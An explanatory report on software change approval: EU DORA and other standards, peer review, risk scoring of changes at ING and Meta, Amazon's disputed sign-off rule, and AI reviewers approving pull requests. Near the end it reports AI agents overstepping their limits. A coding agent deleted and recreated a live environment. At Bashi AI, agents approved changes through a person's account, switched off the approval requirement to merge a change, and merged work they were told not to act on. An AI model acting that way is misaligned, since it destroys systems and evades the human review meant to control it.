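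The technical standard is stricter. Article 17 covers "all changes" and requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them, though the approver doesn't have to be a board. The European Commission explains in the preamble that this separation prevents conflicts of interest and keeps the evaluation objective. Firms must also test changes, prepare a way to reverse them, and assess and approve emergency changes after making them.

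AFME, a trade body for financial firms in Europe, complained that the draft would curtail firms' discretion over change management. Bankenverband, the association of German banks, warned in its *Comments Consultation on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2023) that a single standard for all changes would create a large backlog. It argued that minor changes to low-risk applications should not need approval from the second line, meaning risk and compliance staff outside the business units. It also wanted to add the words "using a risk-based approach". The final Article 17 does not include them, although the preamble calls for requirements in proportion to a firm's size and risks. The article does not mention the second line either. A firm could probably still use ITIL's standard changes if an independent function authorised each procedure in advance.

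PCI DSS applies to organisations that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires documented approval of production changes by authorised parties. Where people review a firm's own code by hand, someone other than the author must do the review, and management must also approve the change before release. The standard also requires separate roles for test and live systems, but lets organisations with few staff use other controls that provide accountability.

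NIST's configuration change control, CM-3, is part of a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. An agency decides which types of change the control covers, then reviews and approves those changes with their security and privacy effects in mind. It must also designate a group, such as a change advisory board (CAB), to coordinate and oversee this work, and set when the group meets. That role is close to the one DORA would leave to a CAB. Separation of duties comes from another control, AC-5, under which the agency identifies the duties that different people must perform.

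The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on company accounts, requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors must examine those controls at larger companies. The act does not mention software changes, but auditors look at changes to the programs behind the accounts because an altered program could misstate revenue without anybody touching the ledger. Puppet and CircleCI observe in their report that many auditors and security staff read the act as forbidding anyone who can commit code from deploying it. They dispute this reading of both the act and SOC 2, a common type of audit of suppliers' controls.

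### How peer review can separate duties

*Accelerate* contains the most explicit argument for peer review as a legal control. Forsgren and colleagues write that a reviewer "can be somebody on the same team", and that a firm can separate duties without a CAB or a separate operations team. They require that the reviewer record the approval in a system such as GitHub and that changes reach production only through an automated process.

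Suppose a developer at a bank wants to change how the bank calculates overdraft fees. The developer submits the code from their own account. A colleague reads that exact version and approves it, also from their own account. The deployment system checks that someone other than the author approved the change, runs the tests and installs the approved version. Neither person can alter the live system directly. The log records who wrote the change, who approved it and when, which tests it passed and when it went live.

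In DORA's 2019 report, Forsgren and colleagues stress that the system must verify who gave the approval. They also want configuration under the same control as code, so that every production change leaves a record. Puppet and CircleCI similarly say that automated deployment, approval by someone other than the author, strong logs and restricted access can together "frequently" satisfy the regulations. They advise firms to work out the details with their auditors and report that the few teams that try this nearly always succeed, but they give no figures.

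Automated deployment matters as much as the review. Swedbank required CAB approval, but staff could change the system without it. If the only route to production had been a pipeline that blocked unapproved changes, they could not have skipped approval by accident. Evading it deliberately would also have been harder, provided developers could not disable the check or edit the log.

This arrangement is easiest for software that a firm writes itself. Swedbank's fault came from a parameter in a supplier's system, and banks often cannot inspect the code they buy, a point Bankenverband made about another part of the EU draft. A colleague can review such settings like code if the firm can store them as files. If staff have to type them into a supplier's screen, the firm needs another barrier, such as a system that holds the new setting until a second person confirms it.

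### When a colleague may not be independent enough

Article 17 is the most serious obstacle to relying on peer review alone, because it separates functions and not just people. Suppose six developers write a bank's payment software and approve one another's changes. If "function" means a person's role in a particular change, a reviewer who neither requested nor wrote the change is independent. But if it means a part of the organisation, all six belong to the function that implements changes, so none of them can approve one.

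The text gives the stricter reading some support, because elsewhere the regulation refers to "users" and "natural persons" when it means individuals. Close colleagues also have the conflict of interest that the rule is meant to prevent. But the preamble calls for flexibility and proportion, and a colleague who did not work on a change can still assess it objectively. A bank that relies on same-team review takes a legal risk that an online shop outside the act's scope does not face. *Accelerate*'s reassurance does not settle the matter, because it was published six years before the technical standard and used PCI DSS as its example.

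A bank that adopts the stricter reading still does not need a committee, because a developer from another team could approve the change, or a risk specialist for the most sensitive systems. Fleming found that approval by a committee from several departments had the worst association with delivery speed. Firms with such committees scored roughly 40–60% lower than firms with very complex approval chains but no committee. Firms with one approval had a median score three times that of firms with six. These scores measure delivery speed, not failure rates. Fleming, like Yates, was writing for the vendor Octopus Deploy.

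Fleming also found that approval chains including the team's manager were faster than single-step approvals without one, perhaps because other departments trust changes that a manager has already checked. Management approval would also help with PCI DSS. But a manager who asked for the change belongs to the function that requested it, so Article 17 would still require someone else to approve it.

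## Predicting which changes will cause incidents

ITIL and DORA advise organisations to match scrutiny to risk, which works only if somebody can recognise a risky change before it goes live. ITIL leaves this to people's judgement. The bank ING and Meta have tried to predict risk from records of past changes. Meta's score finds incident-causing changes about four times as often as chance would. ING's published results are weaker than they look. At both companies, most flagged changes are harmless.

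### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Suppose 2% of changes cause an incident, and a risk score flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 changes, 20 are bad. The score flags 100, of which 12 are bad and 88 are harmless, and it misses the other eight bad ones.

Recall is the share of bad changes that the score flags, here 60%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are bad, here 12%. Precision equals recall times the failure rate, divided by the share of changes flagged, which here is 0.6 × 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.12. Precision falls when failures are rarer, even if recall stays the same. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate at Meta at about two in a thousand. At that rate, the same score would have a precision of 1.2%, so reviewers would examine about 83 flagged changes for each bad one.

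Such a score is still useful. In the 2% example, a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, and the 100 flagged changes include 12 bad ones, compared with two in 100 picked at random. But a flag does not prevent failures by itself. If reviewers found the fault in half of the bad changes flagged, they would stop six of the 20 failures. They would also see 88 false alarms, which could make them less careful.

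### Change records at ING

ING follows ITIL, and its staff describe each planned change in a ticket before anyone approves it. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) studied 175,000 of these tickets, closed between November 2022 and October 2023. It counted a change as bad if it was recorded as the cause of a serious incident, which was true of about 2.4% of changes. Staff do not always record the link, so some bad changes were probably counted as safe.

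ING's ticketing software already rates the risk of each change from 0 to 100, and 60 or more means high risk. Fixed rules estimate the chance of failure from factors such as the number of services affected and past incidents. They also estimate the possible damage, including how hard recovery would be. The rating depends on staff filling in tickets accurately.

Kapel and colleagues compared these rules with three models, HGBC, XGBoost and LightGBM. Each model builds many small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The models used the text of the ticket, the system being changed, the team responsible, the timing, and security and availability ratings. One version of LightGBM also used the team's record, such as how many of its recent releases had succeeded. The researchers trained the models on eight months of tickets, used the next two months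 to choose the score above which a change counts as risky, and tested them on the last two. Testing on later tickets is realistic because a bank can only learn from changes it has already made.

They chose tree models partly because auditors need to see why a change got its score. The SHAP method estimates how much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction. The wording of the ticket influenced predictions most, followed by the system and the teams involved. Most of the factors in ING's existing rules were not among the 15 most influential.

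### What the ING results show

The study reports LightGBM as the best model, with a "weighted recall" of 0.91, against 0.56 for the existing rules. It describes the second figure as the share of bad changes that the rules found, but the published formula calculates ordinary accuracy, the number of correct classifications divided by the number of changes. The formula averages the share of bad changes classified correctly with the same share for harmless changes, weighting each by the size of its group, so the group sizes cancel out.

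Accuracy is a poor measure of a model when failures are rare. If 2.4% of changes are bad, a system that never flags anything is 97.6% accurate, more than any model in the study. LightGBM's precision was 2%, so it would have had to flag almost every change to catch 91% of the bad ones, which would have made its accuracy very low.

Precision and accuracy together give a rough estimate of how many bad changes each method caught. The last two columns below assume that 24 in every 1,000 changes in the test were bad, as in the full year. AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen bad change a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

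| Method | Precision | Accuracy | AUC | Flagged per 1,000 (estimate) | Bad changes caught, of 24 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 4% | 56% | 0.55 | 450 | 18 |
| HGBC | 2% | 86% | 0.61 | 120 | 2 |
| XGBoost | 5% | 89% | 0.71 | 95 | 5 |
| LightGBM | 2% | 91% | 0.67 | 70 | 1 or 2 |
| LightGBM with team records | 4% | 93% | 0.60 | 50 | 2 |

The estimates are approximate because the study rounds its precision figures. They also ignore the extra weight the study gave to severe incidents, which would make the number of bad changes the models caught even smaller. Even so, the existing rules probably caught far more bad changes than any model did, but they flagged almost half of all changes. LightGBM without team records did about as well as picking 70 changes at random.

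XGBoost looks more promising. It flagged about a tenth of changes, caught perhaps a fifth of those that caused incidents, and had a clearly higher AUC than the rules. The study therefore gives some evidence that a model can rank ING's changes better than fixed rules can, but it doesn't show that its preferred model finds most of the changes that cause incidents.

### Using the score before approval

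Engineers would see the score while planning a change, before the approvers decide. If it was high, they could improve the test and rollback plans or reschedule the change. Even if the risk came from something they couldn't change, such as an old server's history, they could add a reviewer, release the change in stages or monitor it more closely. The CAB could focus on the changes with the highest scores and let low-risk ones through with less oversight. At ING, a person would still make every approval decision.

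Kapel and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank changes rather than to sort them into safe and unsafe. That suits the results, because a ranking can be useful even when most of the changes near the top are harmless. The SHAP explanations need care because they show what the model associates with incidents, not what causes them. If vague descriptions tend to go with failed changes, an engineer who rewrites the description may get a lower score for the same change. A team may also look risky because it does the hardest work or reports its faults more honestly.

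### How Meta scores a change

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a proposed code change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a serious incident. The first version used logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted factors, such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the same files had caused incidents before. It could not analyze the code itself, so a change that only added comments could get a high score because it touched a file linked to past incidents.

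In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used a language model to predict which changes at Meta would cause incidents. The model had already learned from Meta's code and past changes, and they trained it further on changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. For a new change, the model reads the title, the code and the author's test plan, which lists the checks the author ran. The probability it gives to label 1 is the change's risk score. Meta ranks changes by score and holds back a chosen percentage with the highest scores.

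The model's test set contained 181,052 changes, 305 of which caused incidents. The changes were from July to October 2023, a later period than the training data.

| Riskiest changes held back | When Meta uses this level | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model | Changes held back per incident caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Weekends | 18.7% | 26.2% | About 113 |
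| 10% | Periods of medium impact on users | 27.9% | 42.3% | About 140 |
| 50% | Periods of high impact on users | 84.6% | 88.5% | About 335 |

At the 10% level, the language model caught about 129 of the 305 incidents by holding back some 18,000 changes, a precision of 0.7%. It did almost as well in another part of the company whose changes it had not trained on, catching 39.4% of incidents at the same level.

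People's own classifications seem to predict incidents less well than Meta's model does. In the FCA's review, the 8% of changes that firms called major caused 19% of the incidents from changes. That is a little over twice the share expected by chance, compared with about four times for Meta's model. The comparison is loose, because the definitions of an incident differ and the approval process may already have stopped some of the worst major changes.

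Meta's latest papers give two figures for the current score. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents, but gives this as an example of what the score is optimised for and reports no test of it. Two months later, Liu and colleagues still cited the earlier result of just over 40%, which is better supported.

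Amazon Prime Video has published much higher numbers. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) report a precision of 93% and a recall of 79% where about 5% of changes cause incidents. But their sample had only 149 bad changes, drawn from the parts of the software with the most incident-linked changes. They also used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of a sample and tests it on the rest, instead of testing on a later period. So the results are a weak guide to how well the model would predict incidents from future changes.

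### From code freezes to selective blocking

Meta built the score to relax its code freezes, which restricted releases when traffic was high or few engineers were on duty. At first it blocked all changes during a freeze, and later only changes to the folders that experts named as riskiest. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked the experts' choices against past incidents. Restricting those folders would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A regression model that held back the same share of changes would have caught 60.8%.

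A developer whose change is held back can rework it, wait for the freeze to end or give a reason for an exception, which a manager may have to approve. During a three-day test in July 2023, Meta held back 26% of changes and then let about a third of those through as exceptions. It had no major incidents, despite record traffic.

In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta held back only 16% of changes. Developers released 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and there were 52% fewer incidents. Meta did not run the old and new methods side by side, so better tests or an easier season could explain part of the fall in incidents. Holding changes back also delays many failures rather than preventing them. A faulty change held back on Saturday can still break the service on Monday, although more engineers will be there to repair it.

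Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that the score has since helped eliminate major code freezes. During one important event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with little effect on the live service.

### What the scores cannot see

A model trained on past incidents has little relevant data on new kinds of change. If an online shop moves to a payment system it has never used, for example, the model has no earlier failures with that system to learn from. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse over time and need retraining.

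Meta's code score also leaves out configuration changes, which are another large source of its incidents. In 2025 Meta was developing separate models for them and described that work as less advanced. Swedbank's failure came from a wrongly set parameter, so a score for code might not have covered it. Meta's language model receives no information about what else is happening that day, so a change gets the same score on a quiet Tuesday as on payday. Managers have to allow for the difference by holding back more changes at busy times.

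Correlations in past data can also lead to the wrong remedy. In Meta's regression model, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files had a higher predicted risk, probably because engineers add reviews and tests where they already expect trouble. Mockus and colleagues chose other predictors for the live system so that its output would not look like advice to test less.

People also change their behaviour once they can see the score. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest changes, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. For half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors abandoned 13% more of these changes, and the share that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%. Review took only 0.45% longer.

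The authors may have made their changes safer, or they may have lowered the scores without making the changes safer. The trial did not measure incidents, and the researchers acknowledge that a lower score is only a model output. The score could be easy to game. Meta's review screen can warn an author that a test plan is too short, and the model reads the plan as text, so a longer plan might lower the score even if nobody ran another test. Splitting a risky change in two might also get both halves under the threshold.

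Engineers are more likely to fix the real problem in a change if they know where it is. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the parts of a change that most influenced the model's prediction. The two top-ranked blocks of code contained the cause of an outage 54% of the time and made up about a quarter of the changed lines. Of 55 responses from engineers, 48 were negative, although people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some objected that the tool highlighted test files or routine code. It could also highlight code that had lowered the model's estimate of the risk.

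### Changes written by agents

Neither the ING study nor Meta's main test reports separate results for changes written by coding agents. Both used data from 2022 and 2023, when such agents were rare.

Meta now uses its score, along with other checks, to help decide which AI-written changes can go live without human review. Adams and colleagues report that changes handled by this system, including some written by people, caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that difference could come from selection, because the system accepts only changes that already look safe. In the 2023 test, the safer half of changes caused 11.5% of incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the riskier half's, even without special treatment. The paper does not give the score's precision or recall on AI-written changes.

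The score could be less accurate for changes written by agents than for those written by people. A developer who writes a clear title and a detailed test plan has often thought carefully about the change, and the model may have learned to associate such text with lower risk. An agent can produce equally polished text for a change it has misunderstood.

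## Amazon's reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes

A company that cannot predict which changes will fail might instead give extra scrutiny to every AI-assisted change. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, had adopted a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon denies this. Internal documents obtained by other news outlets describe a different measure, temporarily stricter review for about 335 critical systems. That measure would select changes by how much damage a failure could do, rather than by AI use and the engineer's seniority.

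### The December disruption

The dispute began with an incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

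Amazon blamed user error, a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and argued that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro requests permission before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

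These accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive step that a person has mistakenly given it permission to take. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company had not said who counted as a peer or whether the requirement covered access by agents.

### A week of outages in March

Amazon's retail site then had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders that day, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. It reportedly lost another 120,000 in an outage on 2 March that showed customers the wrong delivery times.

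Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, contributed to the 2 March outage, according to NDTV. It also reported that the 5 March outage followed a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly meeting on 10 March. A document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg writes that somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing, so it is weak evidence about whether AI-assisted changes contributed to the incidents.

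The report of the sign-off rule comes from the same Financial Times story. According to the account of that story in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Treadwell wrote in an email that the meeting would introduce further limits on engineers' use of AI, including the senior sign-off.

### What Amazon disputes

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

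Some of the conflict is about wording. An engineer who takes an AI tool's advice and then types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. Amazon's count also covers about a week of incidents, whereas the pattern in the internal document went back months, so the document and Amazon's statement could both be accurate. Amazon's claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since bad advice from an AI tool was part of it. Amazon reasons that its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake, which is fair but does not make the advice irrelevant.

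The accounts of the sign-off rule are much harder to reconcile. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to suggest junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. That wording is consistent with a narrower rule, but the company's public post contains no such qualification. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misread the email.

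| Subject | News reports | Amazon's account | What is agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December disruption | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | An engineer's access rights were too broad | One AWS service was disrupted |
| March outages | Four serious incidents in a week | A few unrelated incidents in a week | The retail site had several outages |
| AI's part in March | A factor in a longer pattern | Bad advice in one incident, no AI-written code | One incident involved an AI tool |
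| Senior sign-off | Compulsory for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Not compulsory | Nothing |
| Tighter review of critical systems | 90 days, about 335 systems | Not mentioned in its public post | Neither confirmed nor specifically denied |

### The 90-day reset

The documents call the tighter review a "code safety reset". It covered "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell described this as "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards in parallel, some using fixed rules and others AI agents.

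The reset may explain part of the disagreement. It added approvals for engineers who used AI, but apparently also for those who did not, so a reporter could have interpreted it as a new rule for AI-assisted work while Amazon considered it a general rule for important systems. This explanation doesn't fit the detail about junior and mid-level engineers.

### Whether the rule was heavyweight approval

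According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, senior engineers had to sign off on all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, in addition to Amazon's ordinary code review. In ITIL's terms, each such change would be a normal change with a senior engineer as the change authority. Even a routine edit with a long record of success could not be a standard change if a junior engineer had used AI to write it.

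The reports do not establish whether the senior engineer had to come from the author's own team. If they did, the rule was peer review with a minimum rank for the reviewer, which DORA's findings on external approval do not cover. If the approver came from another team, the rule was external approval and, because it was formally required, heavyweight. Even then, it would probably have been quicker than a change advisory board (CAB), because one engineer can approve a change without waiting for a meeting. The same uncertainty applies to the two reviewers under the reset.

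### Would the rule have prevented the outages?

The reported causes suggest the sign-off rule was a poor match for the outages that prompted it. On 5 March, as at Swedbank, somebody bypassed an existing approval process. Blocking unapproved changes would have addressed that more directly than adding a sign-off.

In the wiki incident, a senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date. But the author would first have had to mention the AI tool's advice, because the finished change might not have shown it.

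Amazon said that only one of the March incidents involved AI. It was probably the 2 March outage, which Business Insider linked to Q. If so, a rule limited to AI-assisted changes could have prevented at most about 2% of the orders reportedly lost in the two outages. The other 98% were lost because of a change that had skipped the normal process.

The December disruption was an access problem, and reviewing code does little to restrain an agent that can act directly on a live system. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident outside Amazon. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make and execute changes to a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from AWS. Narrower permissions, or a second person's approval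 before any deletion, would address this danger regardless of who wrote the code.

### The case for senior sign-off

The best argument for the rule is that AI can produce convincing code based on false assumptions about the rest of the system, and a junior engineer may not notice. An experienced engineer is best placed to question those assumptions. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, told Nolan about one such piece of AI-generated code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database.

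Sign-off may also make up for authors no longer checking their own code. Normally the author understands the code and a reviewer gives it a second look, but one Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If the author hasn't read the code, the reviewer is the first person to do so, and a quick look from a busy colleague is no longer enough.

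Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which senior engineers released nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones, and attributes the difference to the senior engineers' skill at catching mistakes. The survey only modestly supports the rule, because senior engineers may also have more freedom to release code or know better which tasks to give an AI tool.

A temporary sign-off rule is easier to defend than a permanent one. The internal briefing, as quoted by The Decoder, blamed uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". A company in that position could ask senior engineers to review risky changes for three months, note recurring mistakes and write automated tests for them. DORA warns against adding approvals after failures, but a fixed end date makes them less likely to accumulate. The reset had an end date, but the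 reports don't give one for the sign-off rule.

### The case against it

In the queue model described earlier, if a senior engineer can review ten changes a day and the rule raises arrivals from six a day to nine, the average wait grows from a quarter of a day to a full day. An engineer under that pressure might start approving changes without reading them properly.

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that sign-off adds work for a greatly reduced staff, and Last Week in AWS made a similar objection to the peer review that followed the December incident. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. But Roytburg reports that the first 14,000 were mostly middle managers, so the total is a poor guide to how many senior engineers remained to review code.

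The rule would also give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI. Reviewers can't reliably tell from finished code whether an AI tool suggested it, and a company that logs the use of its own tools may miss a question someone asked an outside chatbot. An engineer with an urgent change could avoid a day's wait by leaving AI out of the description.

Amazon employees also faced pressure to exaggerate their AI use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard of AI use, which Amazon closed in May. The same engineer could therefore exaggerate AI use on the leaderboard and conceal it on a change that needed approval. Either habit would make AI use a less reliable sign of risk.

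### Sorting by AI use or by consequence

Whether AI use is a useful warning sign depends partly on how often AI-assisted changes fail. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 pull requests on public projects, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. Many issues never cause an incident, and CodeRabbit profits from concern about them. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but it provided no data.

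Even if the ratio of 1.7 applied to incidents, selecting changes for extra review by AI use would be less efficient than selecting them by the importance of the system. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, half of them with AI. In each half, one change in ten affects a critical system, where a failure does 50 times as much damage as elsewhere. AI-assisted changes fail 1.7% of the time and the others 1%.

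| Changes that get extra review | Number of reviews | Share of expected damage in those changes |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-assisted changes | 500 | 63% |
| All changes to critical systems | 100 | 85% |
| AI-assisted changes to critical systems | 50 | 53% |

Reviewing changes to critical systems covers more of the expected damage than reviewing AI-assisted changes, and takes a fifth as many reviews. For the AI rule to cover as much, AI-assisted changes would have to fail about 5.6 times as often as the others. AI use is more helpful as a second test among changes to critical systems. The AI-assisted half of those changes accounts for 63% of their expected damage, so a company with time for only 50 reviews should start with that half.

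The "AI-assisted" label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Anthropic told Fortune that AI generated 70% to 90% of the company's code. At a company like that, a rule for AI-assisted changes by junior engineers would cover nearly everything they wrote. It would exempt senior engineers, who released the most AI-generated code in Fastly's survey.

Companies still have a reason to record which tool wrote a change. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller says that AI code should be judged against the human error rate, but warns that cloud companies using the same AI coding platform could have the same errors. A record of the tool would help a company find every affected change after the first failure, without requiring a senior engineer to approve each change beforehand.

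### After the reset

A 90-day reset that began in mid-March would have ended in June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published failure rates, review times or lost orders for the period, so there is no measured result for the reset or the reported sign-off rule. A fall in outages would be hard to attribute to the extra reviewers, because the reset introduced automated checks at the same time.

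In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) writes that the company prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. He calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, but Amazon still uses them because Terkowitz and other senior engineers have found that they correlate well with results. The guidelines concern how Amazon assesses its engineers, so they are not evidence that it kept or dropped any approval rule.

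## Coding agents that approve pull requests

Companies that sell coding agents were trying to reduce the need for human review while Amazon was reportedly adding human reviewers for AI-assisted changes. In September 2026 GitHub allowed its AI reviewer, Copilot, to give approvals that count towards merging a pull request, and Anthropic launched a similar product, Claude Ship, in November. Both products record the approval as the AI's own. At the startup Bashi AI, agents instead approved changes through the technical lead's account, and nobody can now tell which of those decisions a person made.

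### From comments to approvals

AI reviewers could at first only comment. When Anthropic released one in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. The tool's agents examined each pull request and attached their findings to the relevant lines, but those findings "don't approve or block your PR", according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* also assumed that the named owner of the code would still have to approve. GitHub had the same limit, and its *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that Copilot's reviews don't count towards the required number.

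Comments can speed up a reviewer's work, but the change still waits until that reviewer is free. An approval that counts can remove the wait. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to very large pull requests and to those written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, it announced that Copilot's approvals could count.

### What Copilot and Claude may approve

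GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready. This assessment affects merging only if an administrator has switched approvals on. Copilot's approval then counts like a colleague's, and new commits cancel it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a tool with three parts. Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward repairs failed tests, resolves conflicts with other edits and responds to reviewers' comments. After each repair, it posts a note on what it changed and how to undo the change. Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides whether to approve, using a policy that the team writes in a file stored with the code.

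That policy sets how many people must approve changes to particular files, and where Claude may approve. An online shop might let Claude approve edits to its help pages but require two people for payment code. If a pull request touches both, the stricter rule applies. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* specifies that Claude reads the policy from the main branch, the shared version of the code, so a developer cannot loosen the rules for a pull request within that same pull request.

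| | Copilot approvals | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Status at launch | Public preview, off by default | Public beta, needs a policy file |
| Who can turn it on | Administrators of the enterprise, organisation or repository | Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch |
| Who can turn it off | The same administrators | An owner of the organisation's Claude account, for every team at once |
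| Possible limits | File paths | File paths, number of changed lines, who opened the request, target branch, or an AI model's view of the risk |
| Changes that still need a person | Those outside the permitted paths | Those for which the policy requires people |
| What it records | An assessment in a comment, and any approval | A check showing whose approval is missing, a comment with reasons, and any approval |

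A team can misconfigure either product. If a repository requires only one approval, the AI can provide it, and nobody but the author has to look at the change. Anthropic warns that the Claude Approvals check cannot block a merge unless the team also makes it compulsory in GitHub, and that an author can count as one of the people the policy requires. It also warns that allowing Claude to approve does not start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Teams can prevent this by letting Claude approve only after Code Review has passed. Without that review, an approval means only that the change fitted the policy. Such an approval resembles ITIL's standard change, except that a team can grant it to a whole folder without first proving that changes there are safe.

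Anthropic offers some evidence that its AI reviews work. On the team that builds Claude Code, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, reversals rose by a fifth. Code Review was only one of the team's checks, so other improvements could explain the lower share. The figures don't measure what happens when Claude's approval replaces a person's.

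### The audit at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Manji is the startup's technical lead and works with two other engineers. The startup was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, so it needed to show how every change reached its product. Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

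From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked changes to Bashi's main branch unless they had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. The team merged 263 changes by 16 October, not counting routine updates by a bot. One of the two engineers' accounts approved 192 of them. The other 71, or 27%, were approved only from the lead's account, and an agent submitted all of those approvals. Markers on 57 of these 71 changes showed that an agent had also worked on the code.

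GitHub's records could not show this, because an approval sent by an agent through a person's account looks exactly like one sent by that person. But Claude Code saves a transcript of each session. Manji searched the transcripts for commands that approved pull requests, including those inside scripts, and matched each to the approval that appeared on GitHub soon afterwards. From 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests by colleagues, and all 86 matched a command from an agent. A hand check of 15 matches found no errors. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so an auditor who arrived two months later would have needed saved copies.

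Even the transcripts show only that an agent sent the approval. Sometimes the agent was passing on a decision Manji had already made, and sometimes Manji had told it to review the change critically and decide for itself. Manji didn't record which approvals were decided by an agent, so some of the 71 changes may have had a careful human decision behind them and others none. The extent of human review is also uncertain for the 192 approvals from engineers. One engineer reported that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, which the engineer checked before posting.

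The lead's account could also change the rules. On 29 September, before Bashi enforced the rules without exceptions, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Agents had issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. Written instructions did little to restrain the agents. One agent merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action. Of the 45 standing corrections that the team wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text.

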